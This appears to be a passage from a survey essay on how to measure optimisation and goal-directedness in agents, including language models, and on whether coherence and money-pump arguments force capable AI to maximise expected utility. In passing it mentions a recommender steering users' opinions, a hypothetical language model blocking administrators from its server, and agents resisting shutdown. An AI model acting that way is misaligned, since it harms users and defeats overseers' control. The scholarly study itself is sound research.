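| Chance of the good outcome | Garrabrant's measure | With the divergence reversed | Yudkowsky's expected bits |
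|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 99.9% | 3.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 100% | infinite | 1 | 1 |

An agent that guarantees the best outcome gets an infinite score if the default left any chance of something worse. The machine that always solves an eight-state puzzle would score infinity instead of 3 bits, and an agent that always turns a coin to the right side would tie with one that designs galaxies perfectly. The measure counts as continuous only because infinite scores are allowed. Agents that are not perfectly reliable are affected too, since raising reliability from 99.9% to 99.9999% adds about 5 bits, nearly seven times as much as raising it from 50% to 90%.

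Reversing the divergence removes this problem, but if the good outcome was impossible by default, the reversed measure gives an infinite score for even a small chance of it. Garrabrant's version gives 3.32 bits for raising that chance from 0% to 90%.

### Adding up several steps

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought the most interesting remaining question was how scores should combine over a sequence of actions, and said they had hardly considered it. One natural condition is that the score for going from a first distribution to a third should equal the sum of the scores for going from the first to the second and from the second to the third.

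*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* studies what happens when an agent optimises for a slightly wrong goal, but it also contains a formula in which optimisation powers add. Its "Boltzmann optimizer" multiplies each state's default probability by e^(k·g), where g is the state's value and k is the optimiser's power, then rescales the results to add up to one. Applying power j and then power k multiplies the probabilities by e^(j·g) × e^(k·g) = e^((j+k)·g), which has the same effect as applying power j+k once.

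The next table compares four measures. Its last column uses an example in which an agent raises the chance of heads from 50% to 90% on each of two independent coins, and the agent's utility is the number of heads.

| Measure | 50% to 90% at once | 50% to 70%, then 70% to 90%, added | Two coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain divided by best-to-worst gap | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Garrabrant's | 0.74 | 0.35 | 1.25 |
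| Garrabrant's, divergence reversed | 0.53 | 0.29 | 1.06 |
| Boltzmann power k, values from 0 to 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 4.39 |

Under Garrabrant's measure, the total score falls by more than half when the agent works in two steps, and it would approach zero if the change were split into ever smaller steps. The measure doesn't add over the two coins either, because the smallest change that gives 1.8 expected heads also makes the coins tend to land the same way. Dividing by the gap gives a measure that adds over steps, but a second coin doesn't raise the score.

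Boltzmann power does well on both tests, but it still depends on the units of value, since doubling all the values halves the k needed for the same result. The paper's model of a continuous world deals with this by making every value function run from 0 to 1, which would again let an irrelevant terrible outcome change the score. Power also grows without limit as the good outcome approaches certainty. Powers add under this particular formula, but the paper's general definition of an optimiser doesn't guarantee that they will. Replacing k with k² satisfies the same definition, and the powers no longer add. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly treats "optimization pressure" as a setting that controls how far an agent's choice of policy can move from a default, which helps with proving theorems but doesn't supply a unit.

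Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, gets additivity from compound growth. An agent repeatedly bets all its resources, dividing them between the possible results, and reinvests what it wins. Its growth factors multiply from round to round, so their logarithms add. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the odds offered treat it as fair, an agent that knows the true chance can grow by 0.53 bits per round on average. This is the KL divergence of the true distribution from the one behind the odds, and equals the reversed score in the table. The underlying result comes from John Kelly's 1956 work, as Qian acknowledges. But the agent doesn't affect the coin. Its growth measures how much better its information is than the odds, which may help it to steer the world later but isn't a measure of steering.

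### Whether utilities belong in the measure

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also considered that the search might be misguided because utility already measures optimisation directly. Probability doesn't directly measure information, so Shannon had something to derive from it, but there may be nothing similar to derive from utility. Proposition 1 supports this view. For one agent with one goal, the gain in expected utility orders actions correctly and adds over steps, and an arbitrary unit does no harm. The unit matters when comparing how strongly agents with different goals optimise. People who discuss very capable machines often want to make such comparisons, and utility alone can't justify them.

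By 2023 Altair, who defines optimisation as a state moving up an ordering, had come to the opposite view. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he said that utilities belong to the separate subject of agents. Unlike natural selection or gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks), an agent weighs gambles, and for that it needs more than a ranking, as with the two doors. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that, on this view, the supposed defect in Yudkowsky's measure may not be so serious.

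*Order-theoretic optimization*, a page by Altair's group Dovetail, says that an ordering shows whether a system is moving up it but not whether the system is optimising more strongly than another. That comparison usually needs a probability measure or a utility function as well. Yudkowsky's measure adds a probability measure, which is enough to score an outcome after it has happened. Scoring an action with uncertain results also requires averaging, and averaging bits means treating them as utilities. An agent that maximised expected bits would choose the gamble over the certain 3.

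## Telling from behaviour whether a system pursues a goal

The measures described so far require a known ranking or utility function. An observer of an unfamiliar system has neither, and must first find out whether it pursues a goal at all. Yudkowsky's compression test was an early attempt to do this. Later tests are based on how the system responds to disturbances, whether it would act differently if its actions had different effects, and how well a goal predicts its choices.

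### Recovering from a disturbance

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set (the basin of attraction), and keeps doing so if something disturbs it on the way. The definition applies to the whole system and doesn't require separating an agent from its surroundings.

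A ball in a bowl meets the definition because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside the bowl, and rolls back if somebody pushes it. A table of moving billiard balls doesn't, because nudging one ball changes where they all come to rest.

Flint treated optimisation as a matter of degree. Adding a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom helps the system recover from more kinds of disturbance, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would otherwise stop it. The system also becomes fragile in a new way, since one wrong bit in the robot's memory may disable it. Another small change to the memory might make the robot carry the ball to the rim instead. Flint called this ability to be redirected by a small change retargetability, and a ball without a robot generally lacks it.

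Daniel Filan's post *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* criticises definitions that compare the outcome with what would have happened without the system. Water stays in a bottle much more reliably with a cap on, so these definitions seem to imply that the cap is optimising for keeping the water in. Flint's definition excludes the cap because the system doesn't move from a larger basin to a smaller target set. Both sets consist of the configurations with all the water inside, since a drop placed outside the bottle doesn't go back in.

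Filan conceded that Yudkowsky's definition also excludes the cap, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description than one that mentions a goal. He therefore added the example of his liver, which is complicated and without which he would die and earn nothing, but which isn't trying to raise his bank balance. Flint replied that Filan and the economy together form an optimising system, and that there is generally no answer to which part is optimising.

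That answer doesn't help somebody who wants to know whether a particular machine has a goal. The definition also counts the ball in the bowl. *Defining optimization* accepts this result, but calls such cases boring and treats agents as the more interesting class. The definition also fits badly with a program that finds the minimum of a function in a single algebraic step, since the program doesn't approach the answer gradually.

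### Changing what the actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed a test that picks out agents. They suggested that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In their example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything chosen for the purpose, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

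Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves as intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the mouse must choose without knowing where the cheese is. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. An experimenter then changes the ice or the usual place of the cheese, and lets the mouse learn about the change over repeated trials.

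| Chance of moving as intended | Chance that cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

A mouse that switches direction according to the table passes the test. A clockwork toy that always heads right does as well in the first row but fails because it never switches.

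Further experiments can separate ends from means. If the experimenter hands out the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse goes, the mouse has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. If instead the mouse's choices stop affecting where it goes, it should also stop responding to the location of the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues proved that a procedure based on such experiments correctly identifies the decisions, the utilities, and which decisions and utilities belong to the same agent. The proof assumes that the experimenter can alter every relevant causal link, that the agents learn of the changes, and that they always respond with an optimal policy and break ties consistently. These assumptions are strong, since a real mouse that wanted the cheese but was slow to learn could behave just like the clockwork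 toy.

Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on where the observer draws its boundary. If somebody replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat carries on as before, so on its own it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, a policy learned by reinforcement (trial and error with rewards) generally fails the test once training has ended and the policy is frozen, while the training process passes.

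The test can reveal goals that designers didn't intend. One proposal for stopping a content recommender from nudging people towards extreme views was to reward it for clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that such a model is usually built from data on past users. If people reacted to recommendations differently, the model's predictions would change, and so would the policy the system learns. By the causal test, the system is therefore influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

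Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, who both contributed to the paper, later criticised its method in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, written with two others. The method finds an agent only if the model has separate variables for the rules that govern the world, such as how slippery the ice is, even though a model can represent the same causal facts without them. It also gives only a yes-or-no answer.

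### How well a goal predicts the choices

Their replacement, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures numerically how goal-directed a system is. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributing goals to a system is justified to the extent that it helps predict the system's behaviour. The first step is therefore to work out what behaviour to expect from a system with a given goal. Agents can pursue a goal badly, so MEG uses a family of predictions that covers every level of success.

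For each expected utility that some policy could achieve, MEG takes the most random policy that achieves it. This assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does. The measure of randomness is the policy's entropy, −Σ π(d) log π(d), where π(d) is the probability of choosing option d. For a single decision, maximising entropy while holding the expected utility fixed makes log π(d) equal to β·u(d) plus a constant, where u(d) is the expected utility of option d. The predictions therefore have the form:

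π_β(d) = e^(β·u(d)) / Σ e^(β·u(d′))

At β = 0 every option is equally likely. As β grows, the prediction concentrates on the best option, and a negative β predicts that the system will favour bad ones. The score is the most that any prediction in the family improves on blind guessing among n options:

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(d) − log(1/n)]

The average E is over what the system actually does. The slope of this average with respect to β is the system's actual expected utility minus the expected utility under π_β, so the best β makes the two equal. When there are several decisions, MEG adds up the improvements, and u(d) must account for later choices.

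Consider a mouse on a floor without ice that can smell which side the cheese is on. Each side is equally likely, and the hypothesis is that the mouse gets a utility of 1 with the cheese and −1 without it. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The prediction matches this when e^β/(e^β + e^−β) = 0.8, which gives β = 0.69. The average log probability is then 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = −0.72 bits, compared with −1 bit for a blind guess, so the mouse scores 0.28 bits. (The paper uses natural logarithms, which turn this into 0.19.)

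| What the mouse does | MEG for getting the cheese |
|---|---|
| Always goes towards it | 1 bit |
| Goes towards it 80% of the time | 0.28 bits |
| Chooses at random | 0 |
| Always goes right | 0 |
| Goes towards it 20% of the time | 0.28 bits |
| Always goes away from it | 1 bit |

A mouse that always goes right is perfectly predictable, but knowing where the cheese is doesn't help predict what it will do. A mouse that consistently avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that consistently finds it, because both patterns are unlikely to arise by accident. Anyone who wants to distinguish the two can make the scores negative for mice that do worse than chance.

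MEG avoids the problem with units that affected Boltzmann power, because doubling the utilities halves the best β and leaves the prediction and the score unchanged. If β stayed at 1, doubling the utilities would raise the predicted chance of going towards the cheese from 88% to 98%. Scores on different tasks still aren't directly comparable, since ten two-way decisions allow up to 10 bits and one allows only 1. The score measures how much evidence there is for the goal, not how badly the system wants it.

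If the observer doesn't know the goal, they can choose some variables, try every utility function over them, and keep the highest score. The result depends heavily on which variables they choose. The mouse that always goes right scores 0 if the variable is whether it gets the cheese, but 1 bit if the variable is where it ends up. Any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score for some goal about its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it outputs isn't informative. If the system is pursuing something that nobody thought to measure, the score may be misleadingly low.

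An experiment in the paper shows that behaviour can suggest the wrong goal. An agent on a 4 × 10 grid had to reach a goal region of one to four squares without being blown off a cliff. Optimal policies scored 37.8 for the true goal, in natural-log units, when the region was one square, and between 16.8 and 21.4 when it was larger. But the best-fitting utility function a neural network could find scored between 32 and 36 in every case. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal of reaching only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the goal it was actually optimising.

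MEG can also make a means look like an end. If a system's choices affect an outcome only through an intermediate variable, the system scores at least as highly for that variable as for the outcome. For example, a person who saves this week only to be rich next year scores at least as highly for this week's savings as for next year's wealth. The causal test can separate the two by cutting the link between them, but MEG measures only how the system behaves in its usual circumstances. A clockwork mouse that turns towards the smell of cheese therefore scores a full bit, even if it would keep turning the same way on ice that reversed its movements.

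### Separating effort from ability

A low score under MEG may mean that a system doesn't have the goal or that it isn't able to pursue it well. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They defined goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measured it as:

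GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Each result is an average. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, and the model's abilities would allow 18 cm. If it averages 17 cm, it scores 2/3. A less able model whose abilities allow only 17 cm would score 1 for the same towers.

The study used four tasks with three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high.

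| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure blocks with an inaccurate tool, then build the tallest tower of two |
| Cognitive Effort | Given the heights, say how to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible |
| Plan and Execute | Also build the towers, with a 20% chance that any action goes wrong and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia |
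| Combined | Do the same without being told the heights |

To find out what a model's abilities allow it to do, the researchers tested each ability separately. For Information Gathering, they asked the model only to measure the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added similar errors to the true heights and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

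The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models: Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. All are now several generations old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1, but seemed to fall slightly short on Information Gathering and the Combined task. Several models reached 1 on Cognitive Effort. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model as well as the task.

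The score also differed from raw performance. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very highly on it because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. The GPT-4 models built towers nearly perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan, so they scored lower.

The shortfall often came from measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it needed the heights only as a step towards something else. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Telling a model to "really go for it" reduced the shortfall somewhat but didn't eliminate it. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps within one conversation, so longer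 conversations don't fully explain the shortfall.

The shortfall may not be a lack of goal-directedness. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, and a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing that goal instead. The formula also relies on models using more of their ability on the small tasks than on the large ones. If a model falls short of its ability on both, the researchers will underestimate what it can do and give it too high a score.

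A newer study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), is motivated by the same concern that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability. It combines ability tests with changes to the agent's environment and tasks that involve several goals. It also uses probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity, to check whether that activity contains information about the goal before and after the model reasons.

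### Who chooses the goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argued that none of this can be an objective measurement. In their view, a score describes only how well the observer's formal model fits the system. Several of their examples alter the story of the mouse:

- There is no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of getting it as any other.
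- A stone replaces the mouse and can't move at all.
- A black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

These cases are a limited problem for MEG. If every option has the same expected utility, every value of β predicts a random choice and the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is then also the highest score possible, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. That is true, but *Measuring Goal-Directedness* makes much the same point by treating a low score as a lack of evidence. Rajcic and Søgaard also suggest that the approach of Everitt and colleagues might handle the stone and the black hole better. But the actual, random and best possible results are all equal in these cases, so its formula divides zero by zero.

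In another example, two mice respond to each other's moves. A causal graph of their decisions contains a loop, which the standard models behind MEG don't allow, and game-theoretic methods quickly require too much computation. Kenton and colleagues do allow loops between the agents' decision rules, which makes it possible to represent the situation but doesn't reduce the computation required.

The objection about how finely to describe a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, some protein or an end to its hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now or only to claim it for later. An experimenter can rule out some of these by offering a different cheese or delaying the meal, but the experiments will always leave finer distinctions untested. The same ambiguity arises with the agent in the cliff experiment, even though the grid is simple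 and the goal is precisely written.

Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a system's goal can be identified by looking inside it. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. The researchers concluded that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for a probe to recognise it, though they allowed that the probes themselves might be at fault. The result is also weak evidence against probes that read a network's activity while it works, like those in the 2026 study. Looking inside may also fail for a reason that doesn't depend on this experiment. A mouse may have learned to look for something yellow without representing cheese at all, so what it is looking for depends partly on its surroundings.

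Filan holds the opposite view, that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works. He wants a definition that somebody could check from a program's source code without running it. A commenter on his post adds that a person can understand a simple optimisation algorithm completely and still regard it as one. But in a later review of the post, Filan wrote that as far as he knew nobody had developed the kind of definition he wanted.

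Rajcic and Søgaard largely accept the reply that these measures are useful in practice even if goals are elusive in theory, provided that researchers state their assumptions. The reply is good for many purposes. Two observers who agree on the variables, the options and the utility functions to try will get the same MEG score. Someone who worries that a language model will block administrators from its server can use that behaviour as the variable and test for it. But a high score doesn't show which goal a system has if several goals predict the same behaviour. In the cliff grid, an agent that wants to reach any goal square and an agent that wants only the nearest ones behave alike until somebody blocks the nearest ones.

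## Whether avoiding sure losses forces an agent to maximise expected utility

Most of the formal work described so far represents a goal as a utility function, and much writing on capable agents assumes that they will maximise expected utility. The usual justification is that an agent that did otherwise would accept a series of trades certain to leave it poorer. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traced this argument to Omohundro and Yudkowsky and concluded that it fails in its simple form.

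### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about preferences between gambles with given probabilities. Two of its four axioms are the usual requirements for a preference ordering, completeness and transitivity, applied to gambles. The other two are:

1. Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between A and C is worse than B.
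2. Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, then it prefers any chance of A, with C otherwise, to the same chance of B, with C otherwise.

By the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. In the game with the two doors, continuity guarantees that some chance of the bicycle is as good as a kettle for certain, and that chance determines the kettle's utility. Independence justifies multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results. If the agent prefers a kettle to a radio, it must also prefer a coin flip that gives a kettle on heads and nothing on tails to one that gives a radio on heads and nothing on tails, since the two gambles differ only on heads.

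None of the axioms is about losing money. Showing that a capable agent will satisfy them requires a further argument, usually a money pump.

### Losing money on inconsistent preferences and beliefs

Bales describes an agent that owns an apple. It prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot, and it will pay a penny each time to swap what it has for what it prefers. After three swaps it has an apple again and is 3p poorer, and after a hundred such rounds it has lost £3.

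An agent that plans ahead can escape this trap. Suppose it knows that there will be only three offers and that refusing one ends the trading. It can foresee that it would then swap the carrot for the apple, so buying the carrot means getting the apple back and being 3p down. It would rather have the banana and be 1p down, so it stops after one swap. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) therefore sets a higher standard, under which the agent must end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew the whole decision problem in advance.

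A different sequence of offers meets that standard. The agent starts with the apple and may pay a penny to leave with it. If it refuses, it may swap the apple for a carrot and leave. If it refuses again, it may swap the apple for a banana. At the third step it would take the banana. It prefers a carrot to a banana, so at the second step it would take the carrot. It prefers an apple to a carrot even at the cost of a penny, so at the first step it pays the penny. But it could have kept the apple for free by refusing every offer. The pump works because the agent chooses at each step according to its preferences at that step. An agent that could commit itself to refusing every offer would keep its penny.

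A Dutch book is the corresponding trap for beliefs, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose an agent thinks that there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain. It will pay £6 for a ticket worth £10 if it rains, and £6 for a ticket worth £10 if it stays dry. The two tickets cost £12 and pay £10 in either case. If it gave each possibility 40%, it would sell both tickets for £8 and then have to pay out £10. Only probabilities that add up to one avoid both losses. The argument assumes that the agent values a ticket at its expected payout and prices each ticket separately. (Other Dutch books use bets at different times to argue for Bayesian updating.)

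### The argument premise by premise

Bales sets out the argument for expected utility as two premises, and adds a third that it needs in order to be useful:

- Exploitability: for each axiom, an agent that violates it will accept some series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss.
- Avoidance: highly capable AI systems will not be exploitable in this way.
- Informativeness: knowing that a system acts as if it maximises expected utility helps to predict what it will do.

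The first two, combined with the theorem, imply that highly capable systems will act as if they maximise expected utility. Bales rejects all three.

The exploitability argument fails to support continuity. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C, but refuse any risk of C, however small, for a chance of A. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, and the same penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. This isn't a guaranteed loss, though it may look foolish, because the agent gets a lower risk of C for its penny. Bales adds that a capable system might well choose like this. If it treated suffering as bad in proportion to the number of people who suffer, it might assign infinite disvalue to infinitely many people suffering, and pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of it. One response is to drop continuity and use existing mathematical models of choice that don't need it, but these restrict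 behaviour less. Another is to keep continuity as a simplifying assumption.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, made a broader objection. Thornley found that none of the "coherence theorems" cited by writers on AI safety proves what they often claim, that an agent must act as an expected utility maximiser or be liable to choose a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none.

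| Result | What it establishes | Role of avoidable losses |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy the four axioms | None |
| Savage | A similar result that derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | None |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Another result of the same type | None |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | None |
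| Dutch book | An agent will accept bets that lose for certain if and only if its beliefs break the rules of probability | Central, but it restricts only beliefs |
| Complete class | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some prior that rules nothing out | Central, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences |

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments with a small theorem. Suppose a function gives the price an agent would pay to move from any possible world to any other, and no round trip costs the agent money overall. Then if the agent would pay to go from world 1 to world 2, and from world 2 to world 3, it must demand payment to go from world 3 back to world 1. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, which is less than expected utility requires. The theorem also assumes completeness, as Shah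 acknowledged, because the function gives a price for every pair of worlds.

By the end of the exchange they agreed that an agent with complete and transitive preferences must act as an expected utility maximiser or risk choosing a dominated strategy. They still disagreed about whether leaving out the words "complete and transitive" was a serious error, which depends largely on whether a capable agent could have incomplete preferences.

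### Two options with no preference between them

Suppose a woman can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither to the other. If adding a dollar to the egg still leaves her with no preference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap between the two. Completeness rules out such gaps, though it allows indifference. If she were indifferent, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg, just as adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar pots would make her prefer that pot.

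Defining her as indifferent whenever she has to choose and might choose either option doesn't make her an expected utility maximiser. She would then be indifferent between the egg and the album, and between the album and the egg with a dollar, but would prefer the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, which violates transitivity.

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such cases in 1997. The woman owns the egg. A trader offers her the album for it, and then offers to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. She has no preference against either swap, so she may accept both and end up a dollar poorer, but her preferences don't force her to. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg, she refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album.

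The policy never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she has turned down X and must choose between Y and Z. If Y is worse than X, the policy requires her to take Z. That would go against her preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, and she would have foreseen that both later options were worse and kept X. Her preferences remain incomplete, and someone who had started with the album could accept the egg minus a dollar under the same policy.

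A simpler policy of swapping only for something strictly better doesn't work as well. If the trader offers the album for the egg, and then the egg plus a dollar for the album, she would refuse the first swap and miss a free dollar. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposed a rule that handles both cases by comparing whole plans. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable from there and picks one that none of the others beat when judged from an earlier point. She doesn't just keep the egg, because that is worse than the plan that ends with the egg plus a dollar.

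John Wentworth and David Lorell had argued that agents with preferential gaps play dominated strategies. Petersen proved that agents who follow this rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when they are uncertain what will happen. The proofs require only that no cycle of preferences and indifferences contains a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than full transitivity.

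A remaining worry is that the rule gradually completes the agent's preferences. Every option the agent turns down limits what it may choose later, so after enough choices it might act like an agent with complete preferences. This matters to Thornley because he wants to use preferential gaps to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down. Petersen replied with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it was free to pick either at the start. For agents that don't know what choices lie ahead, he proved that no completion occurs if no new options appear. If new ones do appear, the number of options that the agent can't compare with one another limits how much completion can occur.

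One commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* thought that this just moves all the completion to the moment the agent picks its plan. Petersen's answer is good if the question is whether the agent could have chosen differently at the start, but the commenter is right that once the agent has a plan, it will often look like an agent with complete preferences. The theorems also don't show that anyone would build or train such an agent. A rule that always ranks the egg above the album avoids the same losses and is simpler to follow.

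Avoiding sure losses also leaves some choices under uncertainty unsettled. Suppose a coin toss decided which of two sealed boxes contains the egg and which the album, and the left box has a dollar taped to it. Both boxes offer the same chances of the egg and the album, so the left one seems better. But however the coin landed, the woman doesn't prefer the left box's contents plus the dollar to the right box's contents. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she should prefer the left box. Choosing the right box isn't a sure loss by her own preferences, so a money pump of the kind described above can't explain why she should prefer the left one.

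Bales, unlike Thornley, suspects that a money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model how a system behaves. Thornley has the better case against the stronger claim that capable systems must have complete preferences, because an agent that follows his policy or Petersen's rule can avoid the pump without having complete preferences.

### Whether capable agents would avoid every pump

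The case for Avoidance is that developers put great effort into making AI systems competent, and being easy to exploit makes a system less competent. Bales doubts that this pressure removes all exploitability. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one.

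A money pump harms an agent only if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to offer. Even a perfect expected utility maximiser remains vulnerable to fraud, threats and traders with better information. Satisfying the axioms also takes effort that could go into something more useful, such as understanding financial markets, and maximising expected utility exactly takes too much computation if the agent describes the world in detail.

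An agent with cyclic preferences might also have reason not to build a successor with acyclic ones. Suppose the apple trader builds a successor that ranks apples first, carrots second and bananas last. The successor would pay to exchange a banana for an apple, although its builder prefers bananas to apples.

These considerations don't remove the pressure towards maximising expected utility. Bales thinks this pressure probably makes systems approximate expected utility maximisers more closely than they otherwise would, especially in situations that arise often and carry a real risk of exploitation. This is a prediction about tendencies, so it doesn't require a system to satisfy the axioms everywhere.

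### Why any behaviour maximises something

Bales's apple trader seemed clearly irrational, but its preferences may contain no cycle if outcomes are described as sequences of items held at particular times. Perhaps it likes having a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three, and thinks this sequence is well worth 3p.

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, gives a construction that works for every possible policy. Let h be the history of everything that has happened so far and a the agent's next action:

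U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The agent gets 1 for every step on which it does what it would do anyway, and less for doing anything else. This construction needs a small correction if the agent's actions affect how long it runs. For example, a robot that always twitches might lose one point by pausing to stop someone from switching it off, then gain thousands by twitching for longer. The correction is to give the agent zero for every step after it first departs from its policy.

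Shah's examples include the twitching robot and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A". Both maximise expected utility in this sense, and nobody can exploit them, but neither seems to be pursuing a goal. The robot might contain an accurate model of the world that has no effect on its movements. Learning that a system maximises expected utility for some function over histories therefore rules out no behaviour. The same construction can represent the woman with the egg and the album as an expected utility maximiser, so Thornley's claim that nobody can do this holds for utilities over the things she ends up with, but not for utilities over everything she does along the way.

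The claim rules out more behaviour when the utility functions are restricted. If utility can depend only on what the apple trader has at the end, paying 3p to get its apple back is a loss. But Shah points out that utilities over momentary states of the world can't capture everything people care about. He expects an agent that explicitly stores a utility function and maximises it to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that fits in its memory must be fairly simple. Bales suggests looking for restrictions in present training methods, or in general reasons to expect simple goals. He adds that beliefs need restricting too. A man who carries an umbrella on a clear day may dislike getting wet, or he may enjoy it and believe that umbrellas attract rain.

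Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagreed with Shah. Training can push systems towards goal-directed behaviour. If developers score a system by the outcome of a task, one that pays 3p to go round in a circle will score lower than one that keeps its apple, and training will tend to remove the circling. This is a good reason to expect some systems to care about outcomes, but it depends on how people train them. It is also consistent with Shah's argument, since he denied only that intelligence by itself implies having goals. He also observed that Omohundro's argument for shared drives begins by assuming that AI systems have goals.

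### From good performance to a model of the world

Selection theorems are another way to reach conclusions about capable agents. They state what structure an agent must have if it does well on a given range of tasks. Nayebi (2026) proved several in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, showing that such agents must have information about how their world works.

The simplest case concerns a world with finitely many states, all visible to the agent. The probabilities of moving between states depend on the agent's actions but don't change over time, and the agent can reach any state from any other. An examiner picks a state, an action, a possible next state and a threshold k. The agent bets on whether n attempts at the action will lead to that next state more than k times, then has to make the attempts.

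For example, the mouse on the icy floor moves as intended 75% of the time. The examiner asks it to bet on whether more than k of 100 attempts to go right from the middle square will succeed, for different values of k. If the mouse always makes the better bet, it chooses "more than k" for every threshold from 0 to 74, and "at most k" from 75 upwards. Nayebi's formula counts the 75 thresholds at which it bets on "more", subtracts a half and divides by 100, which gives 0.745. The examiner can therefore estimate the true probability almost exactly from the bets alone.

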